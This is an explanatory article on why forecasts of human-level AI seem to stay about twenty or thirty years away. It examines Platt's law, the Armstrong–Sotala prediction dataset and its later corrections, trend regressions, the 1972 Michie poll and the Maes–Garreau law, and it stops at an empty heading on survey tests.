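# Is Human-Level AI Always Twenty Years Away? Receding Predictions and When a Constant Estimate Is Coherent

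## The saying that human-level AI is always twenty years away

Since the 1950s, people have been publishing predicted arrival dates for human-level AI, meaning AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can do. A long-running joke is that human-level AI is always twenty years away. A forecast's horizon is the number of years between the date it is made and the arrival date it gives. The complaint behind the joke is that forecasters keep giving a horizon of about twenty years, even as the years pass.

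The standard example comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, who wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable within twenty years, or by 1985, of doing any work a man can do. He had been bolder in a 1957 speech written with his colleague Allen Newell, where he said that machines would "in a visible future" handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for this, but the two men expected extreme changes within about ten years, as Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) points out. Burck (1964) was less hopeful, writing in the Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?* of "the colossal job that remains to be done".

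Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, is another common example, though a less tidy one. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years, so by 2028. The book's opening, in a line that Kirkus Reviews quoted on publication, predicts that robots with human intelligence will be common "within fifty years". Later writers often credit Moravec with a forecast of 2010, but that date was for hardware. Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 10 trillion operations per second, and expected a ten-million-dollar supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a thousand-dollar personal computer to reach it by 2030. The supercomputer came early, as Moravec (2004) reports in *Robot Predictions Evolution*; Virginia Tech had just passed the mark with a cluster costing about six million dollars. Human-level AI did not come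 with it. The horizon in *Mind Children* is therefore 22, 40 or 50 years, depending on the milestone.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) forecast the means to create superhuman intelligence, a higher bar than human-level AI, "within thirty years", or by 2023. He added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which were 12 and 37 years away. As of late 2026, that range has not yet ended. Vinge based his forecast mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but he conceded in a 2003 reprint that this reasoning was insufficient, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He also quoted an older forecast by the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an "ultraintelligent machine" within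 the twentieth century, a horizon of at most 35 years.

### From Platt's remark to Platt's law

Vinge gave calendar years because Charles Platt, a science fiction writer and journalist, had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts "have been making claims like this for the last thirty years". Vinge cites a private communication, so his paraphrase cannot be checked against a published text. The thirty years refer to how long enthusiasts had been making such claims, not to how far ahead they forecast, although "claims like this" suggests that their forecasts looked about as far ahead as his. Vinge wanted to avoid "a relative-time ambiguity". A forecaster can repeat "within thirty years" in any year without being proved wrong, but a forecast of "2030" will eventually turn out right or wrong.

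Later retellings turned the remark into a law. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue from December 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky credits Platt with the rule that any forecast of strong AI, an older name for human-level AI, will put it thirty years after the forecast is made. Yudkowsky was attacking a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Cotra had estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to a human brain, and when somebody could afford it. Her median date was around 2050, and Yudkowsky found it suspicious that such an elaborate calculation produced the familiar thirty years. He also guessed that Vinge had chosen his own headline figure as a nod to Platt. Vinge's text gives that guess little support, because he repeats the thirty years in the body of the paper and presents them as an inference from hardware trends.

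The rule is now called Platt's law, and people usually state it jokingly. When the blogger Scott Alexander discussed it in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* in 2022, he noted that the famous cases fit only loosely. He counted 22 years for Moravec (using the 2010 date) and 22 for the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wrote in 2001 and named 2023. Only Vinge's horizon was exactly 30 years, and he knew of Platt's remark and might have been joking. Cotra's median, which Alexander gives as 2052, was 32 years away. The "twenty" in the joke and the "thirty" in the law are both round numbers for a range of horizons. In a database of 95 predictions, Armstrong and Sotala found that horizons of 15 to 25 years were the most common.

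Alexander also split the law into two weaker statements. The first is that the average predicted date gets about a year later every year. The second is that estimates tend to average about thirty years away. Forecasts from a single year can support the second statement, but only forecasts from many different years can show whether the date is moving.

### A crowd and a single forecaster

Both of Alexander's statements are about averages over many people. The joke is often about a single person who said "twenty years" in 1990 and again in 2010. Either kind of claim can be true without the other.

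Suppose Anna forecasts in 1970 that human-level AI will arrive in 1990, Ben forecasts in 1980 that it will arrive in 2000, and Clara forecasts in 1990 that it will arrive in 2010. None of them ever revises the date. A historian who collects the three forecasts will find a twenty-year horizon each time. At most one of the forecasts can be right, so together they give us reason to doubt that people in general can predict when human-level AI will arrive, but they are not evidence that Anna, Ben or Clara reasons inconsistently. The same limit applies to the forecasts by Simon in 1965, Moravec in 1988 and Vinge in 1993, since each person contributes only one. It also applies to the evidence for the Maes–Garreau law, the claim that people predict favourable technologies will arrive just within their own lifetimes.

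A critic who accuses someone of moving the date needs at least two forecasts by that person, made some years apart and about the same milestone. Such pairs are much rarer than single predictions. A reader's comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* gives an example from a neighbouring field, saying that Elon Musk predicted in nearly every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving Teslas were about a year away. The commenter takes this as a reason to distrust technology executives in general, which again generalizes from one person to a group.

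### Three kinds of series

The table shows several ways successive forecasts can develop, using three invented series with a forecast every ten years. Each cell gives the predicted arrival date, with the horizon in brackets.

| Year of forecast | Fixed date | Constant horizon | Growing horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2030 (40 years) | 2010 (20 years) | 2010 (20 years) |
| 2000 | 2030 (30 years) | 2020 (20 years) | 2025 (25 years) |
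| 2010 | 2030 (20 years) | 2030 (20 years) | 2040 (30 years) |
| 2020 | 2030 (10 years) | 2040 (20 years) | 2055 (35 years) |

In a fixed-date series, the horizon shrinks by one year each year. In a constant-horizon series, the predicted date moves one year later each year, as in the joke. When the horizon grows, the predicted date moves later by more than one year each year, so the event looks further off in 2020 than it did in 1990. The fixed-date and constant-horizon series both give 2030, twenty years away, in 2010, so no one could tell them apart from that year's forecasts alone.

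Real series of predictions are messier. The predicted date may slip by a few months each year, so that the time remaining still shrinks, but more slowly. The date may also move earlier. Cotra's report pointed to the early 2050s, but by February 2026 a date in that decade "no longer seems plausible", according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which describes discussion of dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

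Moravec's changing forecasts are unusually well documented because he wrote their history himself. He recalled thinking in 1974 that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble enough computing power in about ten years. His writing from the period supports this recollection. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) concluded that engineers could close the roughly millionfold gap with the brain in ten years, and that human equivalence might follow "perhaps by the next decade". By the end of the 1970s nobody had launched such a project, and his estimate was about twenty years, provided that people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did. These early forecasts were conditional on money that never came, so the passing of their dates did not refute them.

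From the mid-1980s Moravec extrapolated the falling price of ordinary computers instead. In the mid-1980s he predicted cheap hardware as powerful as a brain by 2020 or 2030, and in the 1990s he predicted it by about 2030. That date stayed nearly fixed even though he raised his estimate of the brain's power from 10 trillion to 100 trillion operations per second, because computing costs had begun to fall faster. His date for machines that actually match people receded. He gave 2028 in *Mind Children* (1988) and 2040 in a 1995 Wired interview with Charles Platt, archived by Elon University. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he predicted that robot brains would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. The horizon therefore grew from 40 years to 45 and then to 51. The wording of the milestone differs slightly among the three predictions, but a 22-year slip in 11 years is hard to explain by wording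 alone.

### The vocabulary of waiting

A predicted date that keeps moving back looks like a result of bad faith or bad reasoning, and sometimes it is. Judging a particular case requires knowing how likely the forecaster thought each possible arrival date was, and a single number such as "twenty years" leaves out most of that information.

A forecaster's prior is their probability distribution over arrival dates before seeing the evidence in question. A forecaster in the year 2000 might have a prior consisting of ten equally likely tickets, each marked with an arrival date. Three are marked 2010, three 2020, two 2030 and two 2080.

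The survival function, written S(t), is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. If t is counted in years from 2000, the forecaster's S(10) is 7 in 10, because seven tickets have dates after 2010. S(20) is 4 in 10 and S(30) is 2 in 10. Published forecasts often give the probability that the event has happened by a certain date, which is 1 − S(t). Cotra's report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution, by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The survival function for those years is therefore 90%, 50% and a little over 20%.

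The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. In the first decade the ticket-holder's hazard is 3 in 10. In the second it is 3 in 7, because reaching that decade without the event rules out the three tickets for 2010. In the third it is 2 in 4. After 2030 it is zero until the 2070s, when it rises to 1. For a smooth distribution, the same calculation applies to ever shorter stretches of time. A constant hazard rate gives the exponential distribution.

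"How many years away is it?" can be answered with a mean or a median. The mean remaining wait, m(t), is the average wait until the dates still possible, weighted by their probabilities. The median remaining wait is the period within which the event has an even chance of happening or, with tickets, the wait until the date on the middle one. In 2000 the mean is 31 years and the median is 20. The mean is longer because of the two tickets for 2080, which raise it without affecting the median. If they were dated 2280, the mean would rise to 71 years and the median would still be 20. If even one ticket had "never" on it, the mean would be infinite, so forecasters who allow that human-level AI may never arrive usually report a median.

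If human-level AI has not arrived by 2010, the forecaster discards the three tickets for that year. The seven that remain have waits of 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 70 and 70 years, with a median of 20 and a mean of 30. The forecaster said "twenty years" in 2000 and says it again in 2010, having only discarded the dates that turned out wrong.

Such a forecaster is coherent, meaning that the successive forecasts are consistent with one set of probabilities updated by Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the weight of each possibility by the probability of the evidence if that possibility were true, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. When the only evidence is that the event has not happened yet, this means discarding the expired tickets and keeping the rest in their old proportions. Other news, such as a research breakthrough, can change the proportions as well. A forecaster who in 2010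 changes the date on the three expired tickets from 2010 to 2030, having learned nothing else, is not coherent, because nothing in the prior justifies the change.

A person's forecasts can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. Someone who in 1900 was certain that the first powered aeroplane flight would happen between 1950 and 1960 could have updated coherently until December 1903, when the Wright brothers flew. An incoherent forecaster who picks a new date every January may happen to pick the right one.

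## What the record of past predictions shows

Much of the evidence for the twenty-year pattern comes from a single collection of predictions. The Singularity Institute (now MIRI) paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature since 1950 for statements about the future of AI, and they found 257. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) interpreted 95 of these as giving a date for human-level AI (a machine with cognitive performance comparable to a human's). The rest, including some philosophical arguments that computers cannot think, gave no usable date.

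Very few of the 95 forecasters had named a year by which they thought human-level AI had an even chance of arriving, so Armstrong read extracts from the sources and chose one date for each prediction. He took the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range, and the median member's date when a source reported the opinions of a group, so a whole survey became a single entry. Some people had forecast AI slightly below human level, and about as many had forecast superintelligence. He used their dates unchanged. He had to judge whether a phrase such as "within thirty years" meant a range with its midpoint 15 years away or an end date 30 years away.

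Armstrong released the figures in *AI timeline prediction data* and encouraged readers to make their own estimates from a copy that omitted his. The collection included his own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207, which he no longer stood by.

### The cluster and the failed predictions

Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, for a total of 34 of 95 (36%). In an earlier blog post, *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong noted that the share rises to 40% without the twelve predictions that looked more than 75 years ahead. The other predictions varied widely, and two experts often gave dates fifty years apart. Nearly two-thirds of the predictions therefore don't fit the claim "always twenty years away" if it is taken literally.

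Armstrong also chose the window after seeing the data. He had set out to test the stereotype of a 20-to-30-year horizon, but the predictions did not fit it well, and he remarked that 15 to 25 years would fit better. A range chosen to match the peak of a histogram will contain a larger share of the predictions than one chosen in advance, so the 36% somewhat overstates the pattern.

Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012. Most dated from before the "AI winter", a slump in the field in the 1980s and 1990s. Armstrong and Sotala saw an "uncanny similarity" between the horizons of these failures and those of the other predictions, and suspected that recent forecasters were repeating old mistakes. But fifteen predictions in a histogram with five-year bars can show only the rough shape of a distribution. The comparison also favours short horizons, since a forecast made in 1990 could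 have failed by 2012 only if its horizon was under 22 years. AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, points out in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* that comparing failed predictions with all predictions differs from comparing old ones with new ones.

No prediction in the collection from before the 1990s, failed or not, put AI more than fifty years away. Armstrong thought this was partly because of how sceptics expressed their doubts. In the early days of computing they tended to call AI impossible, which gave no date to plot. Later sceptics were more likely to say that AI would take a century or two. If he was right, the average time to AI predicted in the collection could have grown without anyone becoming more pessimistic.

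### The mislabelled experts

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the public data had no column recording who was an expert. She traced the mistake to a column recording how each forecaster had arrived at a date, which had eight possible entries, including "causal model", "outside view", "expert authority" and "non-expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions had the entry "expert authority", the same as the number of experts in Armstrong and Sotala's paper, and the other 33 matched the number of non-experts.

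"Expert authority" seems to have meant that the date rested only on the intuition of an expert, either the forecaster or someone the forecaster relied on. An AI researcher who offered a model or an argument would therefore have counted as a non-expert. Moravec, Good, Kurzweil and two other AI researchers, Rodney Brooks and Jürgen Schmidhuber, each appeared in both groups. Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of general AI, counted as a non-expert, while the journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert. Grace found only about ten obviously doubtful labels among the 95, but thought they were enough to make the result unreliable. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

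After the correction, the data no longer support the finding that experts and non-experts make the same predictions, and the 34% and 39% are not figures for those two groups. The paper's test of the Maes–Garreau law still holds, as does the combined count of 34 in 95, which never depended on the labels. Armstrong and Sotala also had a theoretical reason, independent of the spreadsheet, for expecting experts to do badly. People develop good judgement on tasks that repeat and give prompt feedback, and forecasting the first human-level AI does neither.

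The sample would be too small to show that the two groups predict alike even if everyone had been labeled correctly. With 62 people in one group and 33 in the other, the share of each group in the cluster would have to differ by about 20 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

Grace did not have time to redo the analysis, but Armstrong supplied a replacement using four groups. The AGI researchers in the table are people who work specifically on building artificial general intelligence (AGI).

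| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". AI Impacts lists only 13 AGI researchers, so 54% of them is seven people. AGI researchers and futurists nevertheless appear to expect AI sooner than the other groups. Armstrong concluded that every group except "others" still tended to favour horizons of 10 to 25 years. Overall, 36% of predictions fall in that window, the same share as in the original paper, but the window is 15 years wide instead of ten, so the predictions are less concentrated than the original figures suggested.

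Nine years after Grace's post, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still repeats the uncorrected result that expert predictions are "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions". The paper uses this claim to argue for caution about any particular forecast, but the disagreement among forecasters would be enough to support that argument.

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) drew a different conclusion from the same collection, writing that predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", whatever year one asks. A histogram that pools predictions from six decades cannot establish this, because that requires comparing old predictions with new ones.

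### Predictions before and after 2000

AI Impacts made that comparison after cleaning the data. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the researchers removed survey results, duplicates, statements that did not seem to be about general AI, and entries collected in a biased way. If a person had made two predictions less than ten years apart, they kept only one. They also added some predictions that the original search had missed. These changes reduced the dataset from 95 entries to 65.

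They then replaced Armstrong's single date with two. The first is the earliest year by which a statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not to have arrived. The second is the latest year by which the statement implies that its arrival is still less likely than not. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both dates. "I disagree that we will have human-level AI in 2050" gives only the second date, 2050, since the speaker may expect AI in 2051 or never.

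The choice matters most for vague statements. Someone who says "within about 100 years" has a horizon of 100 years on the first reading, but Armstrong's midpoint rule could make it 50. AI Impacts' method can err in the other direction. A person who is sure that AI will exist before the year 3000 is recorded as predicting 3000, even if they expect it by 2040. Across the whole collection, the choice has little effect on the median, which was 2030 under Armstrong's method, both before and after the cleaning, and 2037 and 2033 on the two new readings. The mean moved much further, from 2040 to 2067, because a few very distant dates dominate it.

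On the "more likely than not" reading, predictions made before 2000 had much the same time horizons as later ones. AI Impacts compared the share of each group that expected AI within 10 years, 20 years and so on. The largest gap at any of these horizons was about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. But with only about 18 predictions from before 2000 and 41 from after, a gap would have to reach about 38 points to be significant on a standard test. AI Impacts also cautions that most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so some similarity is expected.

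The mix of forecasters also changed. The collection contains no AGI researchers from before 2000 and 13 from after it, who were optimistic, with a median date of 2033. Other AI researchers after 2000 had a median of 2051, which was about 40 to 50 years ahead for most of them. The seven AI researchers from before 2000 had a median of 1988, and most of them were writing very early. Horizons may therefore have grown among other AI researchers while the arrival of the more optimistic AGI researchers kept the overall figures steady, but seven early forecasters are too few to settle this.

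All six predictions from before 1980 had horizons shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each independently had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability of all six doing so would be 1.6%. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because it treats 1980 as a cut-off chosen before looking at the data. The pattern still suggests that the first people to publish dates were more optimistic than those who came later, which fits the stories about Simon.

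### Fitting a line

A regression can use every year of the data instead of splitting it at 2000. It fits a straight line through the predictions, and the slope shows how they change with the year of the forecast. Suppose the predicted date is D = a + bt, where t is the year of the forecast and a and b are constants. The horizon is then D − t = a + (b − 1)t, so its slope is always one less than the slope of the date.

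| Pattern | Slope of predicted date | Slope of horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Date moves earlier | below 0 | below −1 |
| Fixed date | 0 | −1 |
| Date slips by less than a year each year | between 0 and 1 | between −1 and 0 |
| Constant horizon | 1 | 0 |
| Growing horizon | above 1 | above 0 |

Under Platt's law, the predicted time to human-level AI is always 30 years, so a regression of that time on the prediction date can test separately whether the slope is zero and whether the line's height is 30 years.

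AI Impacts reported a correlation of 0.13 between the year of a prediction and its horizon, again on the "more likely than not" reading. A constant horizon would give a correlation of zero, and with about 60 entries 0.13 is not distinguishable from zero. But correlation measures how closely points follow a line, not how steep the line is. The slope is the correlation multiplied by the spread of the horizons and divided by the spread of the years. If the years of prediction had a standard deviation of 15 and the horizons one of 30, a correlation of 0.13 would mean a slope of about 0.26, or an extra three months of waiting per year. If a few extreme forecasts pushed the standard deviation of the horizons up to 120 years, the same correlation would mean a slope of about 1. The wait would then grow by about a year every year, so the predicted date would recede by about two.

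The correlation of 0.13 that AI Impacts found counts against a fixed date, but a handful of very distant predictions make a fixed date harder to rule out. If forecasters in every era had drawn their dates from the same distribution, the correlation would be about −0.45 with a standard deviation of 30 years, but only about −0.12 with a standard deviation of 120 years.

An argument about Platt's law in December 2021 depended on the same few predictions. After Yudkowsky invoked the law against Cotra's report, Matthew Barnett, a commenter on the exchange, drew the thirty-year line over a graph of the AI Impacts data. He thought the law held up well for a half-joking claim. Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, disagreed in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He expected that a real trend line would not lie close to Platt's and would put the typical forecast made in 2020 at more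 than thirty years away. Astral Codex Ten explains the objection by suggesting that people who judge such a graph by eye unknowingly ignore the outliers.

Barnett then ran an ordinary least squares regression, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared distances from the points. The result supported Karnofsky, since the line did not match Platt's law well and gave a horizon of more than thirty years for 2020. Barnett said the method is very sensitive to outliers. When he dropped all predictions of dates after 2100, a cutoff he admitted was arbitrary, the line came much closer to the law. The median horizon was 25 years.

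An invented example shows how much a single forecast can change a fitted trend. Suppose five people make forecasts in 1970, 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, and each puts AI 25 years away. The fitted line is flat. Now add a sixth person, who in 2010 puts AI 200 years away. The slope rises from 0 to about 2.2, and the line extended to 2020 implies a wait of more than 110 years, though five of the six forecasters said 25 and the median is still 25. The line is fitted by squaring each forecast's distance from it, which gives the one distant forecast more influence than all the others together.

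Dropping dates after 2100 introduces its own distortion. A forecaster could look 140 years ahead in 1960 and stay in the data, but only 90 years ahead in 2010. The cutoff therefore removes more long horizons from recent years than from early ones, which lowers the slope. Keeping every prediction and fitting a line to the medians would be safer. The cutoff also excludes people who expect AI to take centuries, and a fair test of what people predict should include them.

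Comparing 1960 with the early 2020s, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he thought it roughly true that the average predicted date had moved one year later per year, but he did not find this obvious for the period after 1980. Karnofsky thought Yudkowsky would have done better to make a looser claim, that forecasts have stayed within "a few decades" for a long time. The data fit this claim well, partly because it allows horizons to double or halve. Most of the predictions date from 2012 or earlier, so the fitted lines largely miss the recent shift of expert forecasts from mid-century toward the near term, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes.

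### What computer scientists expected in 1972

A 1972 poll suggests that early AI researchers were less uniformly overconfident than histories of AI often claim. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, for instance, cites some of the earliest published predictions, including Simon's 1957 speech, in support of an impression of widespread optimism. In the poll, reported by the British AI researcher Donald Michie, British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated how many years would pass before computers showed adult human-level intelligence.

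| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 |
| 10 years | 1 |
| 20 years | 16 |
| 50 years | 20 |
| More than 50 years | 26 |

These counts come from *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on behalf of Kaj Sotala, and add up to 63 of the 67 people polled. Müller and Bostrom give almost the same numbers as percentages, but their figures must be counts, since as percentages they would add up to only 62%.

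Only 17 of the 63 respondents expected human-level AI within twenty years, and nearly three-quarters chose fifty years or more. The median answer was fifty years, or 2022. Grace (2015) observes in *Michie and overoptimism* that this was a longer wait than almost any later survey has found, even though these scientists had seen far fewer years of disappointing progress.

The poll had 63 respondents, while Grace counted only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the original collection. Armstrong's rule for groups reduced the poll to a single entry, with the same weight as one magazine interview. The poll also seems to have been entered twice, because two other researchers, Firschein and Coles, had reported the same results. Predictions from the early 1970s look far more cautious when counted by person instead of by publication. Part of the difference is probably that people answer surveys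 differently from how they speak in public.

The poll has its own weaknesses. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie wrote almost nothing about the method, and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. The poll also offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected AI in 35 years had to choose one or the other. Grace suggests that many such respondents may have rounded up.

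The rounding affects how well the poll fits Platt's law. When Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, the overall median date for an even chance of AI that could do most human jobs was 2040, about 28 years away. If the median respondent in 1972 meant 50 years, the expected wait had shrunk by 22 years in four decades and the predicted date had slipped by 18, roughly halfway between a fixed date and a constant horizon. If the median respondent meant 35 years, the wait had shrunk by only seven, which is close to a constant horizon. Although the two polls covered different people and different milestones, the comparison counts against the idea that experts in the early 1970s mostly expected AI in twenty years.

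### How much weight the cluster can bear

The cluster at 15 to 25 years is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If 36% of 95 independent forecasters had chosen that window, the true share would probably lie between about 26% and 45%, whereas an even spread of horizons from 0 to 75 years would put only 13% in any ten-year window. But the forecasters were not independent, since some appeared more than once and many had read each other's work. There is also little reason to expect an even spread, because people seldom announce that a technology is due next year or publish a date for one that is 70 years off.

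Some of the concentration must come from rounding. People say "twenty years" or "twenty-five years" far more often than "seventeen" or "twenty-eight", and both popular answers fall in the window of 16 to 25 years. Someone whose unrounded estimate is anywhere from 15 to 27 years can easily land in that window. Armstrong's coding could add to the concentration. If he treated "within forty years" as a range and used the midpoint, it counted as a prediction of 20 years, and "within fifty years" counted as 25.

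The predictions are also not all about the same event. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, found that some people meant a nearly perfect replica of a human, while others meant software that could do a person's job more cheaply. Some required consciousness. So two forecasters who both said "twenty years" may have expected very different rates of progress.

A more serious difficulty is that forecasters who all predicted 2030, and would still predict it a decade later, would produce the same cluster as forecasters who always said "twenty years". Around 70% of the cleaned collection dates from 2000 or later, and the median predicted date under Armstrong's method was 2030, which was 16 to 25 years away for anyone writing between 2005 and 2014. One reader who replotted the data in a comment on Armstrong's blog post saw groups around calendar dates. The early forecasters favoured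 the years up to 2000, many later ones chose the 2020s and 2030s, and four people chose 2200. Another reader replied that such groups are easy to imagine with so few points. Even so, a preference for round calendar years is at least as plausible as a preference for round horizons.

The six predictions from before 1980 gave dates much earlier than 2030, so people have not all been predicting 2030 since the 1950s. These six cannot show when the predicted date moved or whether it moved steadily. Predictions from the 1980s and 1990s would best distinguish the two explanations, because 2030 was still more than thirty years away, but the cleaned collection has only about a dozen of them.

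## Whether people predict AI within their own lifetimes

The predictions may also cluster because people choose dates they can hope to live to see. This idea, called the Maes–Garreau law, began with predictions of mind uploading (copying a person's mind onto a computer), and people later applied it to human-level AI.

### Maes, Garreau and Kelly

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by uploading themselves. They thought a superhuman AI would quickly develop the technology, so they only had to stay alive until somebody built one. In 1993 Maes gave a talk in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", which her colleague Rodney Brooks later described in his book *Flesh and Machines*. Maes had found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted uploading, and compared the dates they predicted with the years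 in which they would turn seventy. According to Brooks, the dates matched for everyone.

Nobody can check this result. Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, reports in The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point* that Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data. The passage Kelly quotes from Brooks doesn't give the number of people or their ages. The ages matter because if most of them were in their early forties and expected uploading in just under thirty years, their dates would have fallen near their seventieth birthdays whatever their motives.

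The journalist Joel Garreau described a similar hope in his book *Radical Evolution* and extended it to other technologies. Kelly combined the two observations in 2007. He defined the Maes–Garreau point as the latest date a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive, which he put at one year short of that person's life expectancy. He stated his law as follows: "Most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point."

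Kelly admitted that he had not researched many other predictions to confirm the law. His main evidence was a chart of every prediction he could find of the singularity, the moment when superhuman AI makes the future impossible to imagine. In half the cases, the predictor would live to see it, assuming a lifespan of 100 years. That falls short of the "most" in the law, even though such a generous lifespan lets a fifty-year-old put the singularity almost fifty years away and still count in the law's favour.

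Kelly also suggested that, apart from any wish to live forever, people find it hard to picture the world after their own death, so they place the events they can picture before it. He pointed out that forecasters expected several upheavals around 2040, by which time most baby boomers would be dead. His examples included the singularity, China's economy overtaking that of the United States, and the world's population reaching its peak. A wish to live forever is unlikely to explain the population forecasts. Forecasters may also have chosen 2040 because, in 2007, it was a round date about thirty years away.

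### A strong claim and a weak claim

Kelly's wording requires only that the predicted date fall before the predictor's death (the weak claim), whereas Maes's story puts the date at the very end of the predictor's life (the strong claim). Let A be the predictor's age, L the age at which they expect to die, and H the horizon of their forecast. The weak claim is that H is at most L − A, and the strong claim is that H is about equal to it.

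Under the strong claim, the horizon falls by about one year for each year of the predictor's age. A 40-year-old who expects to die at 80 would predict AI in 40 years, and a 70-year-old with the same expectation would predict it in 10. The actual decline would be slightly less steep, because people who have already reached 70 can expect to live past 80. The weak claim only sets an upper limit on the horizon, so it does not require old and young people to give different answers.

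Suppose ten people aged 25, 30, 35 and so on up to 70 all say that AI is twenty years away, and all can expect to live to 80. None of them has thought about immortality. The eight who are 60 or younger have predicted AI within their own lifetimes, so 80% of the group fit the weak claim. Three of the ten, aged 55, 60 and 65, have predicted AI within five years of their expected death, which looks like support for the strong claim.

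| Age | If everyone says "twenty years" | If everyone follows the strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 years away, 35 years before death | 55 years away |
| 40 | 20 years away, 20 years before death | 40 years away |
| 60 | 20 years away, at death | 20 years away |
| 70 | 20 years away, 10 years after death | 10 years away |

A sixty-year-old gives the same answer in both columns, so only the answers of younger and older people can show which pattern holds. Counting how many people expect to live to see AI cannot show this, because most people who always say "twenty years" would also expect to be alive then.

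If the strong claim is true, the typical prediction could stay the same number of years away even though each person has a fixed date in mind. For example, if most people who publish predictions in any decade are about fifty, and each expects AI at the end of an eighty-year life, the typical prediction will always be thirty years away, as in Platt's law.

### Tests on published predictions

Kaj Sotala tested the weak claim in a comment on *AI timeline predictions*, using the same collection as Armstrong and assuming a life expectancy of 80. Of 65 predictions, 31 put human-level AI before the predictor's expected death and 34 put it after. When Sotala counted only each person's earliest prediction, 19 of 46 (41%) put it before the predictor's expected death.

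The true share is probably a little higher, because Sotala included people of unknown age only if they gave a date so distant that they would obviously be dead by then. He also listed the gap between predicted date and expected death for 37 people, 18 of whom (49%) predicted AI no later than their expected death. Roughly half of the predictors therefore satisfied the weak claim, far fewer than in the invented crowd, mainly because many real forecasters predicted AI much more than twenty years ahead.

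The same list of gaps tests the strong claim. They range from 41 years before expected death to 184 years after it, and only six of the 37 (16%) are within five years of it. The assumed lifespan makes little difference to this count. Using 70, as Maes did, gives about eight, and no age between 70 and 85 gives more than about nine.

Armstrong thought fifty-year-olds might be slightly more likely to predict AI just within their lifetimes, but called the effect very weak. A habit of saying "twenty-five years" would produce the same pattern, since a fifty-year-old would be 75 by the predicted date.

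In their later paper, Armstrong and Sotala estimated lifespans for the people who made 55 predictions and found that 12 of the predictions (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the strong claim were true of most forecasters, a sample of 55 would almost never contain so few. A weaker tendency is still possible, because some predictions will fall near the predictor's death by chance, as 30% did in the invented crowd.

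A reader of Armstrong's blog post suggested allowing for such accidents by pairing the predictions with the ages at random. Shuffling would change nothing in the invented crowd, because everyone gives the same horizon. If people really did aim for the end of their lives, shuffling would break the link between age and prediction, and fewer predictions would fall near a death. The reader was asking about the share of predictions within a lifetime. Sotala replied that the real share looked roughly like chance, but he was judging by eye and did not report a shuffled figure.

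AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* tests this more directly by correlating age with horizon in the cleaned version of the collection. The correlation is −0.017, so older people expected AI sooner, but by a negligible amount. A few very distant predictions limit what this shows, as they did for the correlation between horizon and year of forecast. With only some sixty entries, they could hide even the slope that the strong claim implies. Counting the predictions that fall near the predictor's expected death avoids this problem, because a date 184 years after someone's death counts as a single miss.

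These tests looked at predictions of human-level AI, while Maes's list was about uploading. AI Impacts argues that if the motive is to avoid death, the law should apply mainly to technologies that might save a person directly. Uploading might do that, but human-level AI would not necessarily. The distinction mattered less to Maes's colleagues, who expected uploading to follow almost immediately from superhuman AI. Nobody seems to have repeated her comparison on a list of uploading predictions that others can inspect, so her observation has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

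### Tests on surveys

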